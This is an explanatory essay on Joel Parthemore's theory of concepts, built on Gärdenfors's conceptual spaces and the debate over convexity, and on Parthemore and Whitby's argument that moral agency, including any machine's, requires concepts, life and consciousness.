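# Joel Parthemore's theory of concepts, and what it implies for moral agency and machine minds

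## What concepts are, and how Gärdenfors maps them as spaces

Joel Parthemore, a philosopher of mind, has developed a theory of concepts, the units from which people, and perhaps some other animals, build their thoughts. His unified conceptual space theory extends a geometric model by the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. In that model a concept is a region of a space, and the closer two things lie in the space, the more alike they are. Parthemore has also used the theory to ask which agents can bear moral responsibility, and whether machines could be among them.

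Parthemore set the theory out at length in *Concepts enacted* (2011), his doctoral thesis at the University of Sussex, and continued the work at the Centre for Cognitive Semiotics at Lund, Gärdenfors's university. He wrote a 2010 paper with Anthony Morse on how concepts and experience give rise to each other. He also wrote several papers on moral agency with Blay Whitby, including *When is any agent a moral agent?* (2013).

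### What a theory of concepts has to explain

Someone who sees a bird on the window sill and expects it to fly off has used the concept BIRD in two ways. They have classified what they see as a bird, and they have applied what they already knew about birds to it. A theory of concepts has to explain both uses, as well as how people acquire concepts, combine them and share them well enough to talk to each other.

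For a long time, the standard view was that concepts are definitions. On this view, the concept BACHELOR consists of UNMARRIED and MAN. But very few concepts have definitions that anyone finds satisfactory, and Shea (2024) reports in *Concepts* that experiments count against the idea that people consult definitions when they sort things. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that people instead use prototypes, which are sets of properties that members of a category typically have. A penguin has enough of the typical properties of birds to count as one, but people judge it an atypical bird, and they classify atypical cases more slowly and with more mistakes.

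But having a concept takes more than being able to sort things. Shea points out that English speakers can hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l" without being able to think about either sound. Parthemore (2014), in *From a Sensorimotor to a Sensorimotor++ Account of Embodied Conceptual Cognition*, names four properties that thought must have if concepts are its building blocks.

Systematicity means an agent can use the same concept, in more or less the same way, across an unbounded number of contexts. A child who has the concept WET can apply it to a dog, a road or a bench, including a bench the child has only seen dry.

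Productivity means that a finite stock of concepts can form an unbounded number of complex ones. With WET, DOG and OWNER, a person can think of the wet dog's owner, the owner's other dog, that dog's previous owner, and so on.

Parthemore traces both properties to the Generality Constraint, which the philosopher Gareth Evans set out in 1982. In Shea's example, anyone who can use the concepts ANJI, BRYCE and LOVES to think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. Under the constraint, a thinker who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G or H, and that *b* or *c* is F. How wide this range must be is open to dispute. *The generality of particular thought* criticises two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and gives a new argument for a weaker one. The difference matters most for infants and animals, whose thoughts may recombine freely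 in some areas of life and hardly at all in others.

The third property, compositionality, is the ability of concepts to be combined and separated again. Someone who thinks of a red bicycle can also think of a bicycle without the red. Parthemore takes this to follow from systematicity and productivity. Many philosophers use the word for a stricter requirement, that the content of a complex thought depends only on its parts and their arrangement, and prototypes are hard to reconcile with it. The typical pet is a dog or a cat and the typical fish is perhaps a salmon, yet the typical pet fish is a goldfish, which nobody could work out from the other two. Prototype theory is compatible with Parthemore's looser definition, but it still has to be supplemented with an explanation of why the typical pet fish is a goldfish.

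Finally, endogenous control means that the agent directs the use of its own concepts. For example, a person packing for a trip on a dry evening can think about umbrellas. If the thought came only when it rained, the weather rather than the person would control it. Parthemore borrows the phrase from the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who preferred it to Kant's term "spontaneity".

Parthemore calls an agent that can think in this way a conceptual agent. Nothing on the list requires language. In *The case for protoconcepts* (2014), he holds that at least a few other species have concepts, and that language extends conceptual thought but does not create it.

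### Symbols, images or skills

Philosophers who accept most of this list still disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. Jerry Fodor holds that a concept is a mental symbol with no internal structure. Its content, as Horsey explains in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts* (2006), consists entirely in law-like relations between mind and world. In Prinz's theory of "proxytypes", concepts get their structure from perception. They are partly unconscious images that draw on several senses at once. Alva Noë treats perception as skilled activity by the whole animal, and Parthemore reads him as holding that concepts are abilities an agent exercises without any inner picture of the world.

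Each position has a weakness. Fodor's symbols recombine as words do, which explains productivity. But people can't build a symbol that has no parts out of simpler ones, so for many years Fodor held that most concepts must be innate. Prinz asked how evolution could have provided an innate symbol for spatulas. Fodor later adopted a milder view. Other theories simply equate concepts with replays of sensing and moving, and Shea links Prinz's theory to this family. Brain injuries provide evidence against such theories, because patients who have lost the motor skills for using a hammer can still name one and explain its use.

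The view that concepts are abilities has trouble explaining productivity, our capacity to combine concepts into new thoughts. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence 2023) illustrates the view with CAT, which might amount to the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. It is hard to see how that ability alone lets anyone think of a cat in a spacesuit. Defenders of the view answer with a regress argument, which Michael Dummett pressed, that if understanding a word requires an inner symbol, then something must also explain how we understand the symbol.

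Parthemore holds that concepts are both representations and abilities. In his thesis he presents Gärdenfors's theory as the one best able to connect the existing accounts.

### Building a conceptual space

Gärdenfors builds conceptual spaces from dimensions, the respects in which things can differ. Dimensions are "integral" if assigning something a value on one requires assigning it a value on the other, as with the pitch and loudness of a tone. Length and colour are separable, because a thing can be assigned one without the other. In *Conceptual Coherence*, Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors (2024) define a domain as a set of integral dimensions that is separable from all others. The stock example is colour, whose dimensions are hue, saturation (how vivid a colour is) and brightness.

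Researchers can recover such dimensions from behaviour. Scholz (2025) describes the usual method in *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*. People judge how similar many pairs of colour patches are. A statistical procedure called multidimensional scaling then places the patches so that the distances between them match the judgements as closely as possible, and the researchers keep the number of dimensions that gives the best fit. The procedure doesn't label the axes, so someone has to recognise them as hue, saturation and brightness.

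Gärdenfors then adds a metric, a rule for measuring distance. The most common is Euclidean, or straight-line, distance. Similarity falls as distance grows, and Gärdenfors adopts the psychologist Roger Shepard's hypothesis that it falls exponentially.

Each concept then gets a prototype, its best example, as a point in the space. Every other point belongs to the concept whose prototype is nearest. Mathematicians call this division a Voronoi tessellation, and it works like a map that assigns every house to its closest post office. The scheme takes little memory or computation, because an agent has to remember only the prototypes and compare a new object only with them. The agent can also learn a concept from a handful of cases.

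In an invented example, hue is fixed at red, while saturation and brightness each run from 0 to 1. The prototype of pink, which is pale and bright, is at (0.3, 0.9), and the prototype of red is at (0.9, 0.6). A paint sample at (0.5, 0.8) is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22, from pink and √(0.4² + 0.2²), or about 0.45, from red, so it counts as pink. It is not a perfect pink, because the theory treats a thing as less typical the further it lies from its prototype.

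Regions formed in this way are convex, which means that if two points belong to a region, everything on the straight line between them does too. A sample *x* belongs with prototype *p* rather than prototype *q* when |x − p|² < |x − q|². Expanding both sides and cancelling |x|² leaves 2x·(q − p) < |q|² − |p|². This is linear in *x*, so the border between the two concepts is a straight line (in three dimensions, a flat plane). For the colours above, a sample is pink when its brightness is greater than twice its saturation minus 0.45. If two points are on the same side of a straight border, the line segment between them stays on that side, so each side is convex. With more prototypes, each region is the overlap of several such half-planes, and an overlap of convex shapes is always convex.

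Colour words need only one domain, but most nouns need several. An apple has a colour, a shape, a taste and a texture, and some of these vary together, as colour and taste do when the apple ripens. Gärdenfors therefore treats a property as a convex region in a single domain, and a concept such as APPLE as a set of regions across several domains, along with the correlations between those regions.

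### The dispute over convexity

Gärdenfors uses convexity as the criterion for a natural concept, the kind that a mind with limited memory would form and find useful. The criterion is meant to exclude contrived concepts such as the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. The theory relies heavily on this criterion to make definite claims about minds, but Hernández-Conde (2016) argues in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that the theory does not require it.

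He first disputes the link with prototypes. Rosch's findings require only that if an object belongs to a category, anything between that object and the prototype belongs as well. Such a region is called "star-shaped" and, unlike a convex region, can have dents. Star-shaped regions predict the same typicality effects as convex ones and take no more memory.

He then attacks the metric. The algebra above no longer works under the "city-block" rule, which adds up the differences along each dimension. In the invented colour example, the samples (0.6, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.3) both come out pink. The first is 0.4 from pink and 0.5 from red, and the second is 0.7 from pink and 0.8 from red. But the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.55), comes out red, because it is 0.45 from red and 0.55 from pink. City-block and Euclidean distance are two settings of one formula, with exponents of 1 and 2. Hernández-Conde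 cites a 1972 experiment in which an exponent of 1.7 best fitted people's judgements of integral dimensions. The borders bend even at that value, though it is near 2.

Even in a Euclidean space, concepts might not be convex. Suppose a person has met hundreds of dogs but only a few foxes, and is therefore readier to call a doubtful animal a dog. Hernández-Conde models this by multiplying the distance to each prototype by a weight that shrinks as examples accumulate. With just these two concepts, FOX becomes a disc and DOG becomes everything around it, which leaves a hole in the DOG region.

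Gärdenfors (2019), in *Convexity Is an Empirical Law in the Theory of Conceptual Spaces*, replies that his critic has misunderstood what kind of claim the convexity claim is. Scholz reads Gärdenfors as making convexity a necessary condition for a concept to be natural. The reply is compatible with that reading if the condition is a hypothesis that experiments could refute. In that case, a list of ways it might turn out false shows only how much it predicts. In a draft of the reply, *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors also denies that convexity depends on Voronoi tessellation. Length and weight have no prototypes, yet "long" and "heavy" cover convex regions of their dimensions. He knows of no psychological data that support the weighted distances.

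Gärdenfors answers two of the counterexamples directly. Hernández-Conde had objected that an apple is not a convex shape because it has a dimple. Gärdenfors replies that his claim is about the space of possible shapes, where any shape between two apple shapes should also be a dimpled apple shape. The other counterexample is that swans are black or white, with nothing in between. He replies that colour isn't what makes a bird a swan, so a yellow bird that was otherwise just like a swan would count as one.

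The reply answers the charge that convexity is an unsupported dogma. It defends the theory's content less well, because a prediction about regions is only as testable as the space they lie in. Gärdenfors concedes this for shape, where he can't test the prediction directly until he has specified the domain's structure. The metric raises a similar problem. Psychologists classify dimensions as integral partly by whether a Euclidean metric fits them better, so integrality isn't independent evidence that the space is Euclidean. The good evidence comes from perceptual domains such as colour, taste and vowel sounds, and applying the theory to FRUIT or JUSTICE is a large extrapolation from them.

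Some researchers keep Gärdenfors's geometry but relax the requirement that concepts be convex regions. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, use star-shaped regions with blurred edges instead, partly to represent how properties vary together. Gärdenfors, in *Applications of Convexity in Semantics for Natural Language* (2024), keeps convexity and extends it to further parts of language. Convexity matters less to Parthemore than to Gärdenfors. When Parthemore summarises the theory he builds on, he relies on prototypes, distances and the repeated redrawing of borders as an agent learns, all of which would still hold if some natural concepts turned out not to be convex.

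## Parthemore's unified conceptual space theory

Gärdenfors describes many separate conceptual spaces, such as those for colour, sound and shape, but he doesn't show how they fit together in one mind. He also doesn't provide algorithms, and predicted that computer scientists would ridicule him for it. Parthemore tries to fill both gaps. His theory places all of an agent's conceptual spaces in one "space of spaces" and provides a recipe for adding concepts to it. He gives the most detailed version in *Specification of the unified conceptual space, for purposes of empirical investigation* (2015). According to Parthemore's *Conceptual change and development on multiple time scales* (2014), Gärdenfors accepts that his own theory implies such a space.

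### Three axes and three kinds of link

The axis of generality is the hierarchy in which an Airedale is a terrier, a terrier is a dog and a dog is a mammal. An agent can add a concept at the bottom of a chain or insert one in the middle. Someone who knows only that Kali is a mammal can later learn that Kali is a cat. The chain has no fixed bottom, because Parthemore denies any basic difference between classes and individuals. His dog Fella is one particular dog, but the concept FELLA also covers all of Parthemore's separate encounters with Fella.

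The axis of alternatives holds concepts that exclude each other, such as TERRIER and COLLIE, or BLUE and GREEN. An agent moves along it by changing the value of one or more integral dimensions. All of Gärdenfors's spaces lie on this axis, so COLOUR, which is a single point in the hierarchy, expands here into the whole range of hues, saturations and brightnesses. An agent can insert new concepts on this axis too, such as CAVAPOO between SPANIEL and POODLE.

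The axis of abstraction runs from the concrete to the abstract, while the thing thought about stays the same. A person can think of a cat as it looks at this moment, as a biological organism or as a creature that may be aware of itself, and one cat can fit all three descriptions. They can also think about how they think about cats. Parthemore also uses this axis to explain reference, the relation between a concept and what it is about. For him, reference is a link from a higher point on the axis to a lower one. The concept UNICORN therefore refers to something, though it exists only in stories.

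The unified space keeps Gärdenfors's link between distance and dissimilarity along the axis of alternatives, but it's unclear what distance means elsewhere. Parthemore holds that the space as a whole is hyperbolic because every axis branches in both directions, so its volume grows much faster with distance than in Euclidean space. But his specification gives no unit for comparing steps on different axes, so nobody can calculate whether DOG is closer to MAMMAL or to CAT.

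Concepts also have three kinds of link to distant parts of the space. "Components" are parts, which come in a certain order and may be necessary or optional. Pitching a ball requires grasping it and then releasing it, as all throwing does, but also taking aim. A living person needs a head and a torso but can do without arms. "Parameters" are dimensions on which every instance must have a value, such as the duration of an activity. Parthemore equates them with integral dimensions, but he uses that term more loosely than Gärdenfors does. He counts both weight and colour as parameters of PHYSICAL OBJECT, though we can judge a thing's colour without judging its weight. "Contextuals" are things that usually accompany a concept. BIRD has a contextual link to flying, for example. More specific concepts inherit this link unless something overrides it, as happens with OSTRICH.

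A social group has a similar conceptual space. Parthemore distinguishes the concepts of an individual, a group and a whole society from one another, and from the words that express them. His example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians have had the concept since the nineteenth century, but he acquired it at school, when a teacher read a novel aloud. His concept changed years later, when he understood that a tesseract has eight cubes for faces, as a cube has six squares. He holds that all concepts change constantly because every new use differs a little from the last, though the change is usually too slow to notice. Fodor denies this. He holds that the ancient Greeks had the same concept of gold as a modern chemist, because both concepts refer to the same metal.

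### The example of lying

In *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, Parthemore and Whitby (2012) apply the three axes to the concept LIE. On the axis of generality, LIE falls under MORAL ACTION, which ultimately falls under CONCEPT. CHEATING ON YOUR TAXES is more specific than LIE, and CHEATING ON YOUR 2012 INCOME TAXES is more specific still.

They look for alternatives by varying the parameters of LIE, which include the liar's choice of words, the extent to which the liar omits important facts, and the extent to which the liar adds falsehoods. Varying the last two produces lies of omission and lies of commission, a distinction they take from the philosopher Sissela Bok. For example, leaving some income off a tax return is a lie of omission, and inventing an expense is a lie of commission.

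On the axis of abstraction, a lie about a lie, or a lie that covers up another lie, is more abstract than an ordinary lie. A mask, which presents a false face, is more concrete. People can also switch between viewing the concept as a thing (a lie) and as a process (lying).

The example shows how hard it is to distinguish the axes. A lie that covers up another lie is still a lie, so it could also go on the axis of generality, as a more specific kind of LIE. The mask is also a problem, because in the 2015 specification all the points along the axis of abstraction concern the same thing, and a mask is not a lie described more concretely. If two people can follow the recipe and put the same concept on different axes, the recipe needs more rules before anyone can use it to predict how a person's concepts are arranged.

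### The software and the planned tests

For his doctoral thesis, Parthemore turned the theory into a mind-mapping program called Charley. Users start with an almost undivided space and split it into more and more regions, whereas ordinary mind-mapping programs let them write down ideas and draw whatever links they like between them. Each region in Charley has a dot that represents its prototype and leads down to the more specific concepts within the region. Charley is meant to help people set out their understanding of a subject so that they can examine and revise it.

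In 2015, Parthemore described Charley as a proof of concept. Users could move freely only along the axis of generality. The axis of alternatives had just two dimensions. The axis of abstraction was missing, so the program could not show the step from a lie to a lie about a lie.

Parthemore calls the recipe "semi-formal". It is precise enough to guide a programmer but isn't yet a formal logic. He hopes to turn it into a non-monotonic logic, in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions, as when we learn that a bird is an ostrich and stop expecting it to fly. The logic would also have to allow for people's inconsistencies, as long as the conflicting thoughts are far enough apart in the conceptual space.

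Parthemore concedes that nobody can observe concepts directly, but he argues that indirect evidence can count for or against a theory. He planned two pilot studies with the linguist Jordan Zlatev and the psychologist Daniel Barratt. Each participant would draw three mind maps, one each for an object, an action and a property. Some would use a program based on the theory, and others a conventional mind-mapping program or pen and paper. The researchers would also vary how much instruction people received. Participants would work alone in the first study and in small groups in the second. The researchers would compare how quickly people finished, how much help they needed, how easily others could read their maps and how satisfied they were. Good results for the new program would suggest that people organise their concepts roughly as the theory describes.

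This would be weak evidence, since people might do well with a program because its interface is good, or badly because they have never seen anything like it, regardless of how their concepts are organised. A reviewer suggested using latent semantic analysis, a statistical technique that infers how words are related from large collections of text. That would avoid the interface problem, but Parthemore thought the theory needed more development first.

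It is also unclear what would count as a counterexample to Parthemore's prediction that every concept is at root a concept of an object, an action or event, or a property. He accepts that some words therefore don't express concepts at all. Unless he can identify those words independently of the prediction, he can dismiss any word that doesn't fit.

The 2015 chapter contains no results, and Parthemore doesn't appear to have published any from these studies since. In *Conceptualization for intended action* (2023), Kaipainen, Hautamäki and Parthemore write that no version of conceptual spaces theory they know of is empirically testable as a whole yet, although they consider one part of it, Gärdenfors's claim about convexity, testable.

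### Abilities and representations

Parthemore's view that concepts are both abilities and representations depends on a distinction between using a concept and thinking about it. Someone who steps around a puddle uses the concept PUDDLE while attending to the puddle itself. Parthemore argues in *Representations, symbols, icons, concepts... and why there are no mental representations* (2013) that "non-representational ability" is the best description of the concept in such cases. If the same person stops to ask what counts as a puddle, they are thinking about the concept. They now find that it presents the world as being one way rather than another and that it could be wrong, at which point it is a representation.

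Parthemore uses a definition from Inman Harvey, a researcher at Sussex, to explain why it wasn't a representation all along. In Harvey's definition, an agent Q uses R to stand for S to an agent T. For example, a host (Q) draws a map (R) of the way to her house (S) for a guest (T). Q and T can be the same person, as when she draws the map to remind herself. On this definition, nothing is a representation, not even a pattern in the brain, unless someone uses it to stand for something. Harvey attributes "minimal representations" to simple artificial creatures, but Parthemore is stricter and holds that only an agent that can reflect has representations.

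In his thesis, Parthemore concludes that there is no single correct account of what kind of thing a concept is, and that both perspectives are necessary. He thinks people can't merge the two, because they would have to step outside their own concepts to do it.

This explains why each side finds its own view obvious. Philosophers who examine their concepts find representations, and those who watch skilled behaviour find abilities. But the dispute is mainly about unreflective thought, because people usually combine concepts without reflecting on them. If concepts are abilities when people do this, Parthemore's theory has the same difficulty explaining productivity as ability theories do. Fodor can also reply that he never meant "representation" in Harvey's sense, since his symbols get their content from their relations to the world, without anyone interpreting them.

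Parthemore argues that conceptual thought requires a mechanism beyond skills of sensing and moving, and he proposes his recipe for the unified space as that mechanism. It includes rules for joining concepts, with rough counterparts of "and", "then" and "or". But Fodor also wanted his symbols for joining things by rules, so the original question remains of whether the mind must contain symbols for the rules to work on. Switching perspectives restates this dispute without resolving it. Parthemore's later work leans towards one side, with Kaipainen and colleagues describing their approach as "at heart non-representational".

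### How concepts and experience shape each other

Parthemore and Morse (2010) offer a more promising answer in *Representations reclaimed*. They argue that concepts and experience give rise to each other and that neither comes first. For instance, a child learns the concept DOG by meeting dogs, and someone who knows the breeds will notice differences between dogs that other people miss.

Parthemore and Morse place mental content on a continuum. Content at one end depends heavily on the situation and on what the body is sensing and doing, while symbols at the other end keep their meaning from one context to the next. They conclude that extreme representationalism and extreme anti-representationalism are both "fatally flawed", since each fits only part of the continuum. This is a claim about mental content itself, so it goes further than saying that concepts look different from different perspectives.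 But extremists on either side would deny that one of the ends exists, so the argument works only if there is good independent evidence for both.

The argument draws on enactivism, the view that cognition arises in the interaction between agent and environment. *The Unified Conceptual Space Theory* (2013) applies this to concepts, locating them in that interaction rather than in the head or the surroundings alone. Parthemore holds that concepts draw even the line between self and world. People need this distinction, but it doesn't mark a division that already existed. They also can't set their concepts aside to see what the world is like without them.

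One objection to this circular picture is that causes normally come before their effects, so if experience and concepts cause each other, it seems that each must come before the other. Parthemore replies that we must consider each direction separately, as an ordinary case of one thing causing another. He concedes that the two directions have no consistent interpretation when taken together. He also accepts that something must have started the process, and he gives this role to innate protoconcepts, simple foundations from which concepts develop.

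He concedes more than he needs to. The two directions of influence are consistent as long as each step happens at a different time. Meeting a dog on Monday changes a child's concept of dogs, and the new concept affects what the child notices about another dog on Tuesday, so no event causes itself. Similarly, with a thermostat, the temperature of the room affects the heater, which then affects the temperature.

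But the dated version supports only the conclusion that concepts and experience influence each other over time. Parthemore also believes that a conceptual agent's perceptions already have some conceptual structure when they occur. In that case the concept and the experience are aspects of a single event, and "causation" is the wrong word for their relation. Kaipainen and colleagues come closer to this view. They call their own circular model a simplification because the influences of the agent's aims and of perception are simultaneous and inseparable. If they are right, considering each direction separately leaves out an essential part of the process.

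### Why anything matters to an agent

Interaction with the world doesn't by itself explain why an agent attends to some things and ignores others. Parthemore raises this problem for the sensorimotor theory that Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë published in 2001. They hold that perceiving is a way of exploring. Someone holding a bottle feels a whole bottle, though their hand touches only parts of it, because their brain is attuned to how the sensations would change if the hand moved. But this doesn't explain why a thirsty person notices the bottle and someone looking for their keys doesn't.

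Parthemore calls his extended version "sensorimotor++", a name Gärdenfors suggested. One of its two additions is emotion, together with the body's awareness of its own states and position. Here he draws on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and an unpublished paper by Morse and Tom Ziemke. On this account, thirst makes water stand out, and an agent without such states would have nothing to guide its exploration.

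The other addition is representation, in the restricted sense above, which lets an agent step back from its immediate situation. Vittorio Gallese and George Lakoff think representation is unnecessary, because they hold that the concept GRASP is just the act of grasping with the movement suppressed. Parthemore objects that people also grasp ideas, and that a concept like PROCRASTINATION is even further from any particular movement.

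Like many enactivists, Parthemore traces what matters to an agent back to its survival, but he admits that he has mostly yet to work out this part of his account. Survival explains why food matters to a hungry animal, but it is much harder to see how it explains why someone cares about collecting stamps or telling the truth. Emotions help to explain this, but then we need to know why people have those emotions about those things.

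The later model by Kaipainen and colleagues gives the agent's goals a direct role in forming concepts. In a four-step loop, the agent focuses on a concept that might help it reach a goal, chooses a dimension along which to divide that concept, acts, and keeps or rejects the new concepts depending on how the action turned out. In one example, an infant divides other people by whether they return a smile, and so learns whom to trust.

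The model chooses a dimension by scoring each candidate from 0 to 1 on three criteria: how well it avoids duplicating other dimensions, how well it separates things into distinct clusters, and how well it avoids groups that are too unequal in size. It raises each score to the power of a weight, also between 0 and 1, and multiplies the results. For example, dividing dogs by size might score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and dividing them by temperament might score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. If every weight is 1, size wins by 0.24 to 0.16. An agent that doesn't care about distinct clusters gives the second criterion a weight of 0, which turns that score into 1 for both candidates. Temperament then wins by 0.81 to 0.40.

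The formula for duplication subtracts a dimension's highest correlation with any other dimension from 1. It should use the absolute value of each correlation. A person's year of birth has a correlation of −1 with their age, so if age is the only other dimension, year of birth scores 2 on a scale that should end at 1, even though it adds no information.

A deeper limitation is that the model takes the agent's goals and weights as given. It shows how a change in what an agent cares about could change its concepts, but it doesn't explain why the agent cares about anything.

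## Why moral agency requires concepts

An agent can have goals without being responsible for how it pursues them. A cat that steals a sausage wants it, but nobody seriously thinks the cat deserves blame. For Parthemore and Whitby, the cat differs from a human thief largely in what it can think. A moral agent needs a concept of right and wrong and a concept of itself as the one who acted, and it must be able to think about its own thoughts.

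They don't set out their argument in numbered steps, but it amounts to this:

1. A moral agent is an agent that others can appropriately hold responsible for its actions and their consequences.
2. To be responsible in this way, an agent must act for the right reasons and by the right means. Producing the right result is not enough.
3. Acting for moral reasons requires an explicit concept of morality, an explicit concept of oneself as the one responsible, and at least an implicit concept of what a concept is.
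4. A moral agent is therefore a sophisticated user of concepts.

### Responsibility, reasons and results

Parthemore and Whitby need "appropriately" to mean that the agent deserves the praise or blame. If usefulness were enough to make blame appropriate, the agent's reasons might not matter, and the argument would fail at its second step. A parent, for example, may scold a two-year-old for biting because scolding works, long before the child deserves blame. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, describe writers who would similarly hold machines responsible because it serves a social purpose.

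Their claim about reasons also needs a small correction. They write that an agent that does the right things for the wrong reasons, or by the wrong means, is not a moral agent. Taken literally, this would excuse most wrongdoers, since a man who kills his aunt for her money isn't acting for the right reasons. The argument works better if a moral agent only has to be capable of acting for moral reasons. We blame the murderer because he had that capacity and didn't use it. Semler defines moral agents in roughly this way in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), as entities that can act for moral reasons and can be responsible for what they do.

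Some researchers in machine ethics, which tries to build machines that behave ethically, care more about results. Behdadi and Munthe quote Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who argued in 2007 that a machine can act correctly in a moral dilemma without free will or intentions. It only has to do the right thing and cite an acceptable principle to justify it. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) don't require a moral agent to have a mind. It must interact with its surroundings, be able to change without an immediate outside cause, and adapt to what happens. Such an agent can be a source of evil, though they wouldn't blame it.

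These views conflict with Parthemore and Whitby's less than they seem to, because the two sides use "moral agent" differently and nobody here claims that the machine deserves blame. But the broader use allows a machine to do wrong without being responsible. If its makers couldn't have predicted what it would do, perhaps nobody is responsible, which philosophers call a "responsibility gap". Parthemore and Whitby want the people involved to divide up the responsibility explicitly, ideally in advance. That closes the gap only if we can fairly blame people for taking a risk whose outcome they couldn't foresee, as we sometimes blame the owner of a dangerous dog.

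Parthemore and Whitby also tie their case to a disputed theory of right action, which holds that an act is right only if its motives, means and consequences are all in order. They leave for another occasion the dispute with utilitarians, who think the right act is whichever does the most good. But they don't need to win that dispute, because a utilitarian can still recognize that a falling branch deserves no praise for knocking out a burglar.

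### The concepts a moral agent needs

A moral agent needs a concept of morality that gives her general principles and lets her see what they require in a particular situation. She also needs an explicit concept of herself. Parthemore and Whitby think every conceptual agent has some implicit sense of itself, perhaps like the one a cat shows when it judges whether it will fit through a gap. But an agent can't hold herself responsible unless she can think of herself as the one who acted, "and not the person over there".

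Parthemore and Whitby expect the most resistance to the idea that a moral agent needs an implicit concept of a concept. She must be able to turn her attention from what she is thinking about to the thought itself, and ask whether it is right, but she doesn't have to be able to say what a concept is, which many people couldn't do. She also needs a practical grasp of how her moral thoughts are connected. If Anji thinks it is wrong for Bryce to hit her, she must be able to connect this with the thought that it is wrong for her to hit Bryce. She must also be able to get from "lying is wrong" to "lying to customers is wrong", and to form a general rule from several cases.

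Systematicity explains how Anji can have the thought that it would be wrong to hit Bryce, but not why she would accept it. A bully can understand the same thought and reject it. Swapping the roles also isn't always valid. For example, a surgeon may cut open a patient even though it would be wrong for the patient to cut open the surgeon. Anji therefore also has to know which differences between people and situations matter morally. An agent can have all the concepts on the list and still reason badly. This supports the argument, because bullies reason badly and are still responsible for what they do.

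The philosopher Nomy Arpaly presents a harder case in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, though he believes, like the adults around him, that this is stealing. When he has the chance to turn Jim in, he can't do it, and he thinks this is weakness. On Arpaly's reading, Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping him right, even though helping him is wrong by Huck's own concept of morality.

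Huck has all the concepts on Parthemore and Whitby's list. He has a concept of morality, though a bad one, and he thinks of himself as the one who will be to blame. Semler points out that work like Arpaly's concerns what people need to act well on a particular occasion, which may differ from what they need to be moral agents at all.

Even so, if Huck's concept of morality contributed nothing to his good deed, it's unclear why someone without the concept couldn't deserve praise for the same deed. Suppose a small child with no idea of right and wrong shares her lunch with a classmate because she can see that he is hungry. It seems reasonable to give her some credit. But we can't fairly blame someone for taking a classmate's lunch unless she could have recognised that it was wrong, which requires the concept. The requirement is therefore more convincing for blame than for praise. The generous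 child still needs simpler concepts, such as HUNGRY, so her case doesn't show that moral agency is possible without any concepts.

### The other conditions, and why an agent must be alive

Parthemore and Whitby set five conditions for moral agency, including the use of sophisticated concepts. They build on Zlatev's hierarchy, in which life makes consciousness possible, consciousness makes the use of signs possible, and signs make language possible.

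A moral agent must first be "embedded" among other moral agents, with whom it shares moral reasons, and "embodied" in a form that lets it carry out the actions for which others hold it responsible. It must also be alive. It then needs the conceptual abilities, followed by the full self-awareness that goes with an explicit concept of itself. Finally, it must use signs to give others evidence of its moral agency. Parthemore and Whitby (2014) write in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artifacts* that a "private" moral world is not enough. The signs can be gestures or pictures, so the agent doesn't need language.

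Parthemore and Whitby define what counts as alive using autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced for systems that continuously produce themselves. A cell makes the molecules of its own membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that makes those molecules. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars, while people outside the process have to build and repair the factory. The definition depends on how a system is organised, not what it is made of, so an autopoietic system needn't contain DNA or have evolved. Parthemore and Whitby accept that an artificial moral agent is possible in theory, but they think it would also have to be artificial life.

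They take their reason for requiring life from Zlatev, who argues that things can have meaning only for a system with values of its own, and that only living systems have such values, because they act to preserve themselves. Since moral meaning is one kind of meaning, they conclude that a moral agent must be alive. This argument has the same gap as Parthemore's account of why anything matters to an agent. A bacterium's need for sugar does little to explain why cruelty matters to a person. And if an agent could care about other people without making and repairing its own parts, it is hard to see why that difference should excuse it from blame.

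### Whether a moral agent must be conscious

Parthemore and Whitby call concepts and consciousness "two sides of one coin". They hold that there are no concepts without some level of consciousness, and no consciousness without some conceptually structured thought, because however we define consciousness, we assume that conscious thought has the structure of conceptual thought and is under the agent's control. But even if all conscious thought is conceptual, a newborn baby may feel pain without thinking about it. Their argument also doesn't show that an unconscious system couldn't have concepts.

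Semler argues that moral agency doesn't require phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. He accepts that a moral agent needs "access consciousness", which only means that information is available for reasoning and memory. Someone can have the concept SANDPAPER without having felt sandpaper. PAIN is a harder case, but we can think about other people's pain without feeling it. An agent that had never felt pain could still know that people want to avoid it, how it affects their behaviour and that causing it is bad. In Semler's view, that is enough for the agent to know its obligations.

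The philosopher Carissa Véliz replies that nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain, but that a moral agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. Semler answers that our own experience is a poor guide to other minds. We can understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we can't imagine what its suffering is like. This doesn't fully answer Véliz, because someone who has felt pain at least knows what sort of thing they are attributing to the octopus. Semler concedes that the argument is partly speculative, since no known being has moral understanding without consciousness.

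Parthemore and Whitby openly call consciousness a prerequisite, although Semler lists them among the writers who presuppose it "more implicitly". But they give no argument that concepts depend on consciousness, and it does not appear in the four-step argument above.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, gives a different argument for Semler's conclusion. It holds that people are good at judging who is a moral agent, although they don't know whether others are conscious, so consciousness can't be one of the conditions. One obvious objection is that we do seem to know that other humans are conscious. Another is that a condition can be real even if it is hard to check. Jewellers could recognise gold long before anyone knew that its atoms have 79 protons. Gudmunsen tries to answer both objections by restricting the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much more uncertain.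 But the restriction weakens the first premise, because we have far less practice at judging whether non-humans are moral agents, and little reason to think we are good at it.

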